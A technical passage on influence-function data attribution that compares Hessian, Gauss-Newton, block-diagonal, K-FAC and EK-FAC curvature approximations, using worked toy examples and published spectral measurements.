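The PBRF uses the Gauss-Newton matrix instead of the Hessian in the original derivation. This substitution can reverse the sign of a score, and it matters most for networks whose training stopped early. At a minimum of the loss, the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues because the loss does not curve downwards in any direction. Away from a minimum, the Hessian can have many negative eigenvalues, and its inverse then no longer describes how a minimum moves.

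Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that the influence function formula holds at a strict local minimum even if the loss is not convex. But early stopping often leaves the Hessian singular or with negative eigenvalues, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains. The Gauss-Newton matrix is now such a routine substitute that *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) uses the term inverse Hessian-vector product (iHVP) for products with the inverse of either matrix.

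### Splitting the Hessian in two

The training loss combines two functions. The network turns parameters into outputs $y_i(\theta)$, and the loss function $\ell(y_i,t_i)$ turns those outputs into a number. Let $A_i$ be the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. Let $C_i$ be the matrix of second derivatives of $\ell$ with respect to the outputs, and let $e_{ik}$ be the first derivative of $\ell$ with respect to output $k$. For a squared loss, $e_{ik}$ is the prediction minus the target, so it is natural to call it the output error. Applying the chain rule twice gives

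$$H=\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i}A_i^\top C_iA_i}_{G}+\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i}\sum_k e_{ik}\,\nabla^2_\theta\, y_{ik}}_{R}.$$

The first term, $G$, is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which is the Hessian the loss would have if we replaced the network with its linear approximation at the current parameters. The second term, the residual $R$, contains the network's own curvature weighted by its output errors.

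For any direction $v$,

$$v^\top Gv=\frac1n\sum_i(A_iv)^\top C_i(A_iv),$$

which cannot be negative if $\ell$ is convex in the outputs, as the squared loss and the cross-entropy loss are. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook, gives this result and adds that $G$ equals the Hessian when the model is linear in its parameters. The residual term has no such guarantee. Hong and colleagues point out that it can contribute curvature of either sign, so discarding it removes information as well as instability.

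The residual term is negligible when the output errors are close to zero on every training example. A zero gradient of the total loss is not sufficient, because non-zero errors on different examples can cancel in the gradient. Language models do not reach near-zero errors on most of their training text, since the next word is partly unpredictable. Their residual term can still be small if the errors average out. If the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies in every context, the expected error is zero, and so is the expected residual term.

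The other case is a network that is nearly linear in its parameters. Hong and colleagues give the example of very wide networks that stay close to their linear approximation throughout training (the neural tangent kernel regime). Ordinary transformers do not stay close to linear for a whole training run, but they may for a while. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, trained a 150-million-parameter transformer and saved a checkpoint after every tenth of training. From each checkpoint, they trained a linearised copy of the network and compared its progress with the real run.

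At a batch size of 64, the linearised copy of the network from the halfway checkpoint predicted the true decrease in loss to within 10% for only 1% of the training budget. From the 90% checkpoint, the prediction held for the full 10% of the budget tested. With the loss also replaced by its quadratic approximation, which left $G$ as the only curvature, the prediction failed almost immediately from the halfway checkpoint but held for 8.4% of the budget from the later one. This suggests that, late in training, the residual term matters little in the directions in which the parameters move. It is weaker evidence about the flat directions, which can dominate the inverse of the curvature matrix.

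### ReLU networks

A ReLU activation passes positive inputs through unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Hong and colleagues show the effect on the residual term with the network $y=w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)$. Its second derivative with respect to either weight alone is zero, but the mixed derivative is $x$ when the unit is active. In an ordinary feedforward ReLU network, the residual term is likewise zero within each layer's block but can be non-zero between layers. *Beyond Folklore* (2019) attributes the zero blocks to the fact that a layer's output is linear in its own weights when its input is fixed. The Gauss-Newton block for a single layer is therefore exact.

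*Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning* (2017) shows that, for convex losses, a network with piecewise-linear activations has no smooth saddle points with respect to a single layer's parameters. Negative curvature appears only when weights in different layers change together. The matrix $R$, the Hessian minus the Gauss-Newton matrix, has a zero diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to zero. Unless $R$ is zero, it adds negative curvature in some directions and positive curvature in others.

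For a two-layer ReLU network with a squared loss, *Rethinking Activation Functions* (2026) bounds the difference between the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix by the average product of error size and input size. The bound holds as long as no unit switches on or off, and it implies that the matrices are equal at zero loss. In the paper's experiment, the largest eigenvalues stayed close for most of training after the first 100 updates.

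These results do not fully carry over to transformers. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) shows that piecewise-linear activations are not enough when a network also multiplies activations together or normalises them. Transformers do both in their attention and normalisation layers.

### A network with two weights

The smallest network with these problems has two weights and outputs their product, $w_1w_2$. It has one training example with target 1, so the loss is $\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$. Writing $e=w_1w_2-1$ for the output error, the gradient is $e\,(w_2,w_1)$ and the Hessian splits into

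$$H=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}w_2^2&w_1w_2\\w_1w_2&w_1^2\end{pmatrix}}_{G}+\underbrace{e\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}}_{R}.$$

Suppose training stopped at $(0.5,0.5)$, where the output is 0.25 and the error is $-0.75$. The gradient is $(-0.375,-0.375)$, which lies along $(1,1)$. In that direction the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ has eigenvalue 0.5 and the residual term contributes $-0.75$, so the Hessian has eigenvalue $-0.25$. Along $(1,-1)$, $G$ has eigenvalue 0 and the Hessian has eigenvalue 0.75. The example's score on itself is the gradient times the inverse matrix times the gradient. Since the squared length of the gradient is about 0.281, this score is $0.281/(-0.25)\approx-1.13$ with the Hessian and $0.281/0.5\approx0.56$ with $G$.

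$G$ has no inverse here because one of its eigenvalues is zero. But the gradient has no component along the corresponding eigenvector, so the calculation can leave that direction out. The table shows the same calculation at other points and with damping.

| Weights | Damping | Hessian, along (1,1) and (1,−1) | Gauss-Newton, along (1,1) and (1,−1) | Self-score, Hessian | Self-score, Gauss-Newton |
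|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | −0.25, 0.75 | 0.5, 0 | −1.13 | 0.56 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.3 | 0.05, 1.05 | 0.8, 0.3 | 5.6 | 0.35 |
| (0.9, 0.9) | 0 | 1.43, 0.19 | 1.62, 0 | 0.041 | 0.036 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | no inverse | no inverse |

A self-score should be positive, because reducing an example's weight should make the model fit it worse. The undamped Hessian gives a negative score. Damping of 0.3 makes the score positive but ten times the undamped Gauss-Newton value, because it moves the eigenvalue from $-0.25$ to only $0.05$.

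The Gauss-Newton value is also the exact derivative of the undamped PBRF. Starting from an output of 0.25, the PBRF minimises $\tfrac12(y-0.25)^2-\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}(y-1)^2$. The output changes at a rate of $-0.75$ per unit of $\epsilon$. The slope of the loss with respect to the output is also $-0.75$, so the loss rises at a rate of $0.5625$ per unit of $\epsilon$.

As both weights grow from 0.5 to 0.9, the Gauss-Newton score falls smoothly from 0.56 to 0.036. The Hessian score falls towards minus infinity, then jumps to plus infinity at about $(0.577,0.577)$, where the eigenvalue along $(1,1)$ crosses zero. It then comes down to 0.041. Two checkpoints from the same run, just on either side of that point, would have very large Hessian scores of opposite sign even though the networks are almost identical.

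### Negative, flat and omitted curvature

**Negative curvature.** The implicit function theorem requires only that the Hessian be invertible, so it can still apply when some eigenvalues are negative. At a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss curves downwards in some direction, the theorem describes how the saddle moves. Gradient descent normally moves away from saddles, so a retrained model would not normally end up at one. The network above has a saddle at the origin. A Newton step with the Hessian from $(0.3,0.3)$ lands near it, at about $(-0.07,-0.07)$, whereas gradient descent from the same point would end at $(1,1)$.

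The same problem explains the sign error at $(0.5,0.5)$. There the inverse Hessian predicts that downweighting the example increases both parameters, moving them towards a perfect fit to that example. The Gauss-Newton matrix predicts that both parameters decrease. Anyone using the Hessian can check for negative self-scores. A positive definite curvature matrix always gives positive self-scores, so a single negative one proves that the Hessian is not positive definite.

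**Flat directions.** At $(1,1)$ the residual term is zero and the two matrices are identical, but neither has an inverse. Every point on the curve $w_1w_2=1$ fits the data perfectly, including $(2,0.5)$, so the loss does not determine where on the curve the weights should be. Switching from the Hessian to the Gauss-Newton matrix cannot fix this. With damping $\lambda$, if the query gradient and the training gradient both have a component of 1 along a flat direction, that direction contributes $1/\lambda$ to the score, an amount set by the damping rather than the data. The contribution is 10 when $\lambda=0.1$ and 1,000 when $\lambda=0.001$.

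An exactly flat direction of the full Gauss-Newton matrix is often harmless. Under a squared loss, moving along it leaves every training output unchanged to first order, so no training gradient has a component in that direction. This is no longer guaranteed when $G$ is computed from a sample of the training data, because a direction that is flat for the sample may not be flat for the remaining examples. It is also not guaranteed for the Hessian, which can have a zero eigenvalue because $G$ and $R$ cancel. This happens at $(0.577,0.577)$, where the gradient lies entirely along the zero-curvature direction.

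Adding weight decay to the two-weight network creates a minimum where the Hessian is right and the Gauss-Newton matrix is stable but wrong, because it omits some curvature. With a penalty of $\tfrac{0.19}{2}(w_1^2+w_2^2)$, the point $(0.9,0.9)$ becomes a strict local minimum. The penalty keeps the weights too small to fit the target exactly, so the error of $-0.19$ remains however long training continues. The penalty also adds 0.19 to every eigenvalue of both matrices, giving 1.62 and 0.38 for the Hessian and 1.81 and 0.19 for the Gauss-Newton matrix.

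If the example has weight $1-\epsilon$, the output at the minimum is $1-0.19/(1-\epsilon)$, and the example's own loss rises at a true rate of 0.0361. The Hessian gives this value exactly, while the Gauss-Newton matrix gives 0.0323, about a tenth too low. The error would be larger for a gradient component along $(1,-1)$, because the Gauss-Newton matrix has half the correct curvature in that direction and would double the component's contribution to a score. More damping would not restore the missing curvature.

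Whether omitting the residual term is an error depends on what the score is meant to estimate. The Gauss-Newton score is still correct for the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), because the PBRF's first term has no output errors at the starting parameters and therefore no residual term there.

### Measured spectra during training

How often these problems occur depends on the spectrum, the full set of Hessian eigenvalues. For large networks, researchers estimate it with the Lanczos algorithm, which repeatedly multiplies the Hessian by a vector. After $m$ products, it returns $m$ representative eigenvalues, each weighted by the estimated share of the spectrum it represents. The algorithm finds the largest positive and most negative eigenvalues first. Meterez and colleagues use the rule of thumb that $m$ steps resolve eigenvalues down to about $1/m^2$ of the largest, so their 1,200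 steps cover about six orders of magnitude. Storing the vectors for one checkpoint took about 750 gigabytes.

Cai, Huang and colleagues made the broadest measurements on transformers in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026). They examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 pretraining runs, with models of 43 to 787 million parameters. The Hessian's smallest eigenvalue was negative across these runs, but after the initial warm-up its magnitude was at most a tenth of the largest positive eigenvalue. They call this state the edge of convexity. A quadratic approximation with a negative eigenvalue diverges at any learning rate, although the real training run remains stable.

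Inverting the Hessian gives the most weight to eigenvalues that are small in magnitude, including negative ones. Even with a ratio of one tenth, a Hessian that is close enough to convex for an optimiser can therefore have an inverse that is useless for attribution.

For models trained with Adam, an optimiser that gives each parameter its own step size, Cai and colleagues define these ratios on a Hessian rescaled by those step sizes. Meterez and colleagues also measured a rescaled Hessian but got a different result. At a batch size of 64, the negative eigenvalues were as large in magnitude as the positive ones, and at 1,024 they were much larger. The corresponding directions lay almost entirely in the first layer of the transformer's feedforward blocks. Meterez and colleagues suspect the cause is neurons that rarely activate, for which Adam's record of past gradients shrinks towards zero,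 inflating the rescaled curvature. Only Cai and colleagues trained with weight decay, which may explain part of the disagreement. Rescaling changes the size of the eigenvalues but not how many are negative, and it leaves an undamped influence score unchanged.

The share of negative eigenvalues is harder to measure than their size, because most eigenvalues are too close to zero for their sign to be clear. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) avoids this problem by projecting the Hessian onto 24 directions and counting the negative eigenvalues of the projection. The models were fine-tuned on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, under three conditions called Balanced, Light and Heavy. In the Balanced condition, no negative eigenvalues remained by the middle of training. The Light and Heavy conditions still had averages of 3.0 and 4.3 at the end, or about 13% and 18%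 of the projected directions. The training data can therefore determine whether negative curvature disappears, although 24 chosen directions may not represent the whole model.

Most of the Hessian's spectrum lies near zero. Granziol (2025), in *HessFormer*, estimated the spectrum of a 70-billion-parameter model. The eigenvalues clearly away from zero had a combined spectral weight of roughly $10^{-10}$, or about seven directions out of 70 billion. The estimate used at most ten Lanczos steps, too few to tell whether the remaining eigenvalues are exactly zero. Granziol also found large negative outliers, including one of about $-82{,}000$. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, report extremely large negative eigenvalues for a 120-billion-parameter open-weight OpenAI model.

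These results for the largest models probably exaggerate the negative curvature of the training loss. The training data for the 120-billion-parameter model were unknown, and Granziol and Juarev call their plot only indicative. For Pythia 12B, whose training set is public, Granziol found that the negative eigenvalues disappeared as he used more of that set. On text that he describes as outside the training data, they shrank but remained large. Small samples can also bias the smallest eigenvalue downward. Cai and colleagues show that the smallest eigenvalue of a mini-batch Hessian is on average at or below that of the full Hessian, sometimes by a wide margin. Anyone checking for negative curvature before computing influence scores should use the model's actual training data, and enough of it that the smallest eigenvalue stops changing.

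The Hessian's largest eigenvalue often grows during training. With full-batch gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$, it typically rises to about $2/\eta$ and hovers there, a pattern known as the edge of stability. Cai and colleagues found a generalised form of this behaviour in much of language-model pretraining, but not after sufficiently large cuts in the learning rate or at small batch sizes. The largest eigenvalue of a finished model therefore depends partly on the learning-rate schedule used to train it.

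Basu and colleagues linked less accurate scores to a growing top eigenvalue. Epifano and colleagues dispute this link because earlier work found no tendency for this eigenvalue to rise with network width. A large top eigenvalue makes the inverse harder to compute, but the score depends more on the eigenvalues near zero.

Meterez and colleagues' comparison of the two spectra is less encouraging in this light. Without Adam's rescaling, the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix always agreed for the largest eigenvalues, which matter least for influence. In the tail, the Gauss-Newton eigenvalues fell roughly in proportion to $i^{-0.96}$, where $i$ is the rank of the eigenvalue, and the Hessian's in proportion to $i^{-0.65}$. For every hundredfold increase in rank, the Gauss-Newton eigenvalues shrink by a factor of about 83 and the Hessian's by about 20. The Gauss-Newton eigenvalues therefore become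 smaller relative to the Hessian's in the part of the spectrum that the inverse amplifies most. Neither spectrum changed much between the halfway point and the end of training, so the difference remains when training finishes.

### Which matrix to use

The Hessian is the better choice when the scores are meant to predict the effect of retraining from the current solution, the network has reached a strict local minimum, and the model is small enough to confirm that every eigenvalue is clearly positive. Small networks trained to convergence with weight decay can meet these conditions. For most other networks, the Gauss-Newton matrix is the safer default because it rules out sign errors from negative curvature and is the correct matrix for the PBRF. It can still lower attribution quality, as Hong and colleagues found in small networks, especially early in training.

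A user can check how much the substitution matters for a particular query by computing $s=(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla f$ and comparing $s^\top Hs$ with $s^\top Gs$. This adds only two matrix-vector products to a calculation that already needs many. In the two-weight network, with the example itself as the query, $s^\top Hs$ is $-0.5$ times $s^\top Gs$ at $(0.5,0.5)$, which exposes the negative curvature, and $0.88$ times $s^\top Gs$ at $(0.9,0.9)$. A large difference means that the residual term $R$ matters along the direction the score depends on, so the Gauss-Newton score should not be taken as a prediction of retraining. A small difference is weaker evidence that the substitution is safe, because $R$ can still couple $s$ to other directions.

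## Simplifying the curvature matrix and what each simplification costs

Replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix removes the negative eigenvalues but doesn't make the matrix any smaller, so practical methods simplify it further. They drop the curvature between layers, then approximate each layer's remaining block as a product of two small matrices, a method called K-FAC. EK-FAC refines K-FAC by re-estimating the eigenvalues of that product. It is hard to calculate how much each step reduces attribution quality, though the storage it saves is easy to calculate. Hong and colleagues measured the reduction in quality step by step, in networks small enough to compute the full Hessian.

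### Dropping the curvature between layers

Group the parameters by layer, and let $A_{i,l}$ be the columns of the Jacobian $A_i$ that belong to layer $l$. The block of the Gauss-Newton matrix that links layers $l$ and $m$ is

$$G_{lm}=\frac1n\sum_i A_{i,l}^\top C_i\,A_{i,m}.$$

The block-diagonal approximation sets every block with $l\neq m$ to zero:

$$G\approx\mathrm{diag}(G_{11},\dots,G_{LL}).$$

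A program can now invert each layer's block separately, so the computation scales with the sum of the cubes of the layers' parameter counts instead of the cube of the total. For ten layers of a million weights each, at four bytes per entry, memory falls from 400 terabytes to 40 and the inversion from about $10^{21}$ operations to $10^{19}$, but both are still far too large.

The discarded blocks record how similarly two layers change the network's outputs. If two layers can make the same change, the exact matrix accounts for the overlap. The block-diagonal version computes each layer's response as if the other layers were frozen, then adds the responses.

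The two-weight network with output $w_1w_2$ shows the effect if each weight is treated as a layer. At $(0.5,0.5)$ every entry of $G$ is 0.25, and the block-diagonal version keeps only the two on the diagonal. The example's self-score is then $0.281/0.25\approx1.13$, twice the Gauss-Newton value of 0.56. In a chain of $L$ equal weights, the score would be $L$ times too large. If every score were too large by the same factor, the ranking would not change, but the overlap between layers usually differs from one direction to another. The block-diagonal matrix is also invertible here, although $G$ is not, because it wrongly assigns a curvature of 0.25 to the flat direction $(1,-1)$.

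Some theory suggests that the discarded blocks should be small. Hong and colleagues cite an analysis of networks with one hidden layer and a cross-entropy loss, in which the off-diagonal terms carry factors of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is a predicted probability. These factors vanish as predictions become confident. But in the Gauss-Newton matrix, the output curvature $C_i$ also multiplies the diagonal blocks, so confident predictions do not by themselves make the discarded blocks small relative to the diagonal ones.

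A more recent proof shows that off-diagonal blocks shrink relative to diagonal ones as the number of classes grows, for linear models and networks with one hidden layer at random initialisation. This is encouraging for language models, which choose among tens of thousands of tokens, but the proof does not cover deep, trained networks. In Hong and colleagues' ten-class networks, the share of the Gauss-Newton matrix in blocks that link different layers rose strongly with depth and fell only slightly during training.

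### One layer as a product of two small matrices

K-FAC makes use of the form of a layer's gradient. A fully connected layer multiplies its input activations $a$ by a weight matrix $W$. Let $b$ be the gradient with respect to the layer's output. The gradient with respect to $W$ is then the outer product $ba^\top$, which written as one long vector is $a\otimes b$. The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product: $X\otimes Y$ replaces each entry $x_{jk}$ of $X$ with the block $x_{jk}Y$. The exact block for the layer is

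$$G_{ll}=\mathbb E\big[aa^\top\otimes bb^\top\big],$$

and K-FAC approximates it by averaging the two parts separately:

$$G_{ll}\approx K_a\otimes K_b,\qquad K_a=\mathbb E[aa^\top],\quad K_b=\mathbb E[bb^\top].$$

*Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi et al., 2025) describes the exact block as a sum of many Kronecker products. K-FAC replaces this sum with a single Kronecker product.

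For a softmax classifier with cross-entropy loss, the Gauss-Newton matrix equals the Fisher information matrix, which is the average outer product of gradients when labels are drawn from the model's own predictions. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains that this is why methods developed for the Fisher matrix also apply to influence functions. To estimate $K_b$, an implementation draws a label from the predicted probabilities and backpropagates the loss on that label. Dangel and colleagues report that implementations usually draw one label per example. Using the actual training labels saves a backward pass but approximates a different matrix, the empirical Fisher.

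A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its exact block is a million by a million and takes up 4 terabytes. The two K-FAC factors are 1,000 by 1,000 each and together take up 8 megabytes. Because $(K_a\otimes K_b)^{-1}=K_a^{-1}\otimes K_b^{-1}$, the two factors can be inverted separately, which takes on the order of $2\times10^9$ operations instead of $10^{18}$. To apply the inverse to a layer's gradient $V$, written as a matrix of the same shape as $W$, a program computes $K_b^{-1}VK_a^{-1}$ without forming the large matrix.

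Averaging the activation and gradient factors separately loses information about which activations occur with which gradients. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs. On 60% of the examples both $a$ and $b$ are $(1,0)$, and on the other 40% both are $(0,1)$. Only the weights $W_{11}$ and $W_{22}$ receive a gradient, and their exact curvatures are 0.6 and 0.4. Both factors are diagonal with entries 0.6 and 0.4, so K-FAC assigns the two weights 0.36 and 0.16. It also assigns 0.24 to each of the other two weights, whose true curvature is zero.

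If the training gradients follow the same pattern, the true self-score is $1/0.6\approx1.7$ for an example of the common kind and $1/0.4=2.5$ for one of the rare kind. K-FAC gives 2.8 and 6.25, which are both too large, and the ratio of the rare score to the common score rises from 1.5 to 2.25.

The factorisation is exact for deep linear networks, which have no activation functions, when they are trained with a squared loss. The backpropagated vectors are then the same for every example, so the sum separates into two factors. Dangel and colleagues use these networks to test K-FAC code. This test is worth running on any new implementation, because errors are easy to make and hard to see in the scores. For example, forgetting a constant in the loss only rescales the matrix, which leaves the rankings unchanged unless the user adds damping, because the constant changes how strong the damping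 is.

### Re-estimating the eigenvalues

The eigenvectors of $K_a\otimes K_b$ are the Kronecker products of the eigenvectors of the two factors. Let $p_j$ be an eigenvector of $K_a$ and $q_k$ one of $K_b$. K-FAC assigns the combined direction the eigenvalue

$$\mathbb E\big[(p_j^\top a)^2\big]\;\mathbb E\big[(q_k^\top b)^2\big].$$

EK-FAC keeps the direction but replaces the product of averages with the average of the product:

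$$\Lambda_{jk}=\mathbb E\big[(p_j^\top a)^2\,(q_k^\top b)^2\big].$$

$\Lambda_{jk}$ is the exact block's curvature along that direction. To multiply by the inverse, a program rotates the layer's gradient into these directions, divides each coordinate by $\Lambda_{jk}$ plus the damping, and rotates back.

In the example with two kinds of input, EK-FAC recovers the exact curvatures of 0.6, 0.4 and two zeros. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the correction requires another pass over the training data. It also requires storing one more number per weight. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025), which uses EK-FAC in place of a purely diagonal Fisher matrix, gives the size of the corrected diagonal as the number of inputs times the number of outputs. For the layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the corrected diagonal adds a million entries to the two million in the eigenvector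 matrices, for a total of 12 megabytes.

The correction cannot help when the directions are wrong. Suppose the layer's input is $(2,1)$ on half the examples and $(2,-1)$ on the other half, and $b$ always equals $a$. Both factors are diagonal with entries 4 and 1, so K-FAC assigns the four weights curvatures of 16, 4, 4 and 1. These already equal the average squared gradients, so EK-FAC changes nothing.

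But the gradients of $W_{11}$ and $W_{22}$ always have the same sign, and so do those of $W_{12}$ and $W_{21}$. The exact block therefore has only two non-zero eigenvalues, 17 and 8. The exact block, with its flat directions left out, gives each example a self-score of 2, while EK-FAC gives 4.

Hong and colleagues point out that, for its chosen directions, EK-FAC uses the diagonal that minimizes the error in the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. EK-FAC is therefore at least as close to the exact block as K-FAC by that measure. This guarantee is weaker for influence scores because they use the inverse, which depends most on the smallest eigenvalues, while the largest dominate the Frobenius norm. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* describes EK-FAC's inverse products as biased. More data does not remove this bias, but an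 iterative solver that uses EK-FAC as a preconditioner can reduce it.

### Convolutions and other shared weights

The derivation above assumes that each weight acts once per example. A convolution applies the same small filter at every position of an image, so its gradient is a sum over positions, $\sum_t b_ta_t^\top$. The exact block then contains a term for every pair of positions:

$$G_{ll}=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t}\sum_{t'}a_ta_{t'}^\top\otimes b_tb_{t'}^\top\Big].$$

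A filter applied at 1,024 positions gives more than a million terms, one for each pair of positions $(t,t')$. Treating activations and gradients as independent does not reduce these terms to a single Kronecker product, so the usual approximation for convolutions adds two assumptions. The first is that backpropagated gradients at different positions are uncorrelated, which removes all terms with $t\neq t'$. The second is that the statistics are the same at every position, so one pair of factors can represent the whole image. This second assumption fails at borders, where the filter often covers padding, and in photographs with the subject in the centre.

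The first assumption can change the curvature substantially. Suppose a single weight acts at two positions, with activation 1 at both. If the backpropagated gradients are 1 and 1, the total gradient is 2 and its square is 4. If they are 1 and $-1$, the total gradient and its square are both 0. The approximation gives a curvature of 2 in both cases.

Dangel and colleagues note that the linear layers inside attention also share their weights, across the tokens of a text. They name two variants of K-FAC for shared weights, "expand" and "reduce". The expand variant treats each position as a separate example, as in the approximation above. The reduce variant combines the positions before forming the factors, which gives the exact answer in the two-position example. A user who wants the influence of a whole document should check which variant the software applies, because the score depends on the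 document's total gradient.

### Measuring the cost of each step

Hong and colleagues trained on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and used another 179 as queries. Their networks were fully connected with tanh activations, so the residual term does not vanish within layers, unlike with ReLU. They trained with plain stochastic gradient descent and no weight decay. One sweep varied the training length from 10 to 1,000 epochs in a network with eight layers of 16 units, another varied the depth, and a third varied the width of a network with a single hidden layer. The largest network had about 10,000 parameters.

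To measure the true effects, they drew 100 random halves of the training set and trained 50 networks with different seeds on each half, for about 5,000 retrainings per setting. They averaged the query results over the 50 seeds before computing the LDS, which removes much of the noise between training runs.

They used no damping, because the same damping would affect each matrix differently. They computed a pseudo-inverse instead, which inverts every eigenvalue larger than $10^{-4}$ in magnitude and sets the rest to zero. For an approximate matrix $\widehat H$, they then measured

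$$\text{error}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\lVert H\widehat H^{-1}v_i-v_i\rVert^2}{\lVert v_i\rVert^2},$$

where the $v_i$ are training gradients and $H$ is the exact Hessian. If $\widehat H^{-1}$ were a perfect inverse, multiplying by $H$ would return the original gradient and the error would be zero.

Across all settings, matrices with lower error generally gave higher LDS. The Hessian was best or tied with the Gauss-Newton matrix, followed by the block-diagonal version, EK-FAC and K-FAC. All methods did worse in deeper networks, and the differences between them narrowed late in training.

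The table shows how much each of the four steps contributes to the total change between the Hessian and K-FAC. The first number in each cell is the step's percentage of the increase in matrix error, and the second is its percentage of the fall in LDS.

| Hidden layers × width, epochs | Hessian to Gauss-Newton | Gauss-Newton to block-diagonal | Block-diagonal to EK-FAC | EK-FAC to K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
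| 8 × 16, 10 epochs | 3.5 / 71.6 | 6.7 / 13.1 | 29.6 / −2.3 | 60.2 / 17.6 |
| 8 × 16, 100 epochs | 2.6 / 19.4 | 12.6 / 26.3 | 26.8 / 30.4 | 58.1 / 24.0 |
| 8 × 16, 1,000 epochs | 0.04 / 5.2 | 8.3 / 47.0 | 50.7 / 8.7 | 41.0 / 39.2 |
| 1 × 16, 100 epochs | 0.1 / 11.7 | 6.6 / 8.8 | 28.5 / 33.8 | 64.8 / 45.6 |
| 4 × 16, 100 epochs | 0.2 / 39.7 | 9.2 / 25.0 | 38.6 / 11.7 | 52.0 / 23.6 |
| 1 × 32, 100 epochs | 1.3 / 11.8 | 19.9 / 47.3 | 9.1 / 10.0 | 69.7 / 30.9 |
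| 1 × 64, 100 epochs | 3.8 / 18.6 | 21.6 / 25.4 | 39.2 / 20.8 | 35.4 / 35.2 |
| 1 × 128, 100 epochs | 9.2 / 14.5 | 19.9 / 42.8 | 26.2 / 10.5 | 44.8 / 32.2 |

The LDS figures add up to 100 in every setting, so they are shares of the total fall in LDS. The paper's text instead describes the 71.6 in the first row as a drop in percentage points, which would be most of the distance between a perfect LDS and zero. Because the figures are shares, a large one can correspond to a small loss. At 1,000 epochs, for example, the block-diagonal step causes 47% of the fall, but the methods' LDS values are close together by then and the total fall is smaller.

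The abstract attributes most of both the matrix error and the loss in influence quality to K-FAC's eigenvalues. This is roughly right for the matrix error. The step from EK-FAC to K-FAC accounts for more than half of that error in five of the eight settings and for the largest share in six.

That step never accounts for more than 46% of the fall in the LDS, and it is the largest contributor in only two settings. At 10 epochs, almost three quarters of the fall comes from replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, although this replacement contributes only 3.5% of the matrix error. At 1,000 epochs, its share of the fall is about 5%, and the largest contributor is the loss of curvature between layers. Even the two factorisation steps together, from the block-diagonal matrix to K-FAC, cause most of the fall in only three settings.

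The shares are also not precise to the decimal places reported. In networks with one hidden layer, the block-diagonal step accounts for 9% of the fall in LDS at width 16, then 47%, 25% and 43% as the width doubles each time, although Hong and colleagues describe the effect of width as small and smooth. There is no obvious reason why curvature between layers would vary this way. When the total fall is small, modest noise in the individual LDS values can move the shares this much. The negative share at 10 epochs, where EK-FAC did slightly better than the block-diagonal matrix it approximates, may also be noise. Hong and colleagues acknowledge considerable uncertainty early in training and in deep networks.

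### What matrix error predicts

Matrix error was a good guide to which of two approximations gives better scores for a given network, but a poor guide to how much better. Part of the reason is visible in the error formula. Write $r_i=H\widehat H^{-1}v_i-v_i$ for the part of a gradient that the approximate inverse gets wrong. If $H$ is invertible, the resulting error in the influence score is

$$\nabla f^\top\widehat H^{-1}v_i-\nabla f^\top H^{-1}v_i=\nabla f^\top H^{-1}r_i.$$

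The error measure uses the length of $r_i$, but the score depends on $r_i$ after another multiplication by the inverse Hessian. That multiplication amplifies errors in flat directions, which the error measure weights the same as errors in steep ones.

The measure also weights underestimates of curvature more heavily than overestimates. An approximation that gives a tenth of the true curvature along some direction has a squared relative error of $(10-1)^2=81$ there, while one that gives ten times the true curvature has an error of only $(0.1-1)^2=0.81$. Because the LDS is a rank correlation, an approximation that is ten times too small in every direction would have the same LDS as the correct matrix, despite its large matrix error. K-FAC's large share of the matrix error may partly reflect such differences of scale, which do little harm to rankings.

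In the paper's appendix, Hong and colleagues compared the eigenvalues of EK-FAC and K-FAC with those of the exact blocks and found that EK-FAC's were always closer. They also compared the eigenvectors with the largest 20% of eigenvalues and found that agreement improved with training and declined with depth, which suggests that the Kronecker structure fits deep networks less well. Both comparisons mostly describe steep directions, so they don't show how inaccurate the approximations are in flat ones.

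The LDS shares are more useful to someone with limited compute. In a deep network stopped early, re-estimating K-FAC's eigenvalues would recover little of the scores' lost accuracy, because most of the loss comes from omitting the residual term. In a network trained for a long time, re-estimating them recovers more, but EK-FAC still omits all curvature between layers. The shares also depend on the order in which Hong and colleagues applied the simplifications. Dropping the blocks between layers might have reduced accuracy by a different amount if they had started from the Hessian instead of the Gauss-Newton matrix.

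Hong and colleagues' threshold of $10^{-4}$ may also affect the results. It removes the flattest directions, where curvature errors usually matter most, and it removes a different set for each matrix. It also makes the Hessian safer to invert than it would be in practice. They did not vary the threshold or compare it with damping, and they list both as future work. Most users apply damping, so the percentages may not apply to their scores, even for a network of the same size.

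The study's larger limitation is that it covers only one small dataset with ten classes and no convolutional networks or transformers, so it does not test the additional approximations for shared weights. Hong and colleagues say that the LDS values and the ranking of the methods may not hold in larger models. Very wide networks may behave more linearly, which would reduce the error from the Gauss-Newton step.

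### EK-FAC in larger models

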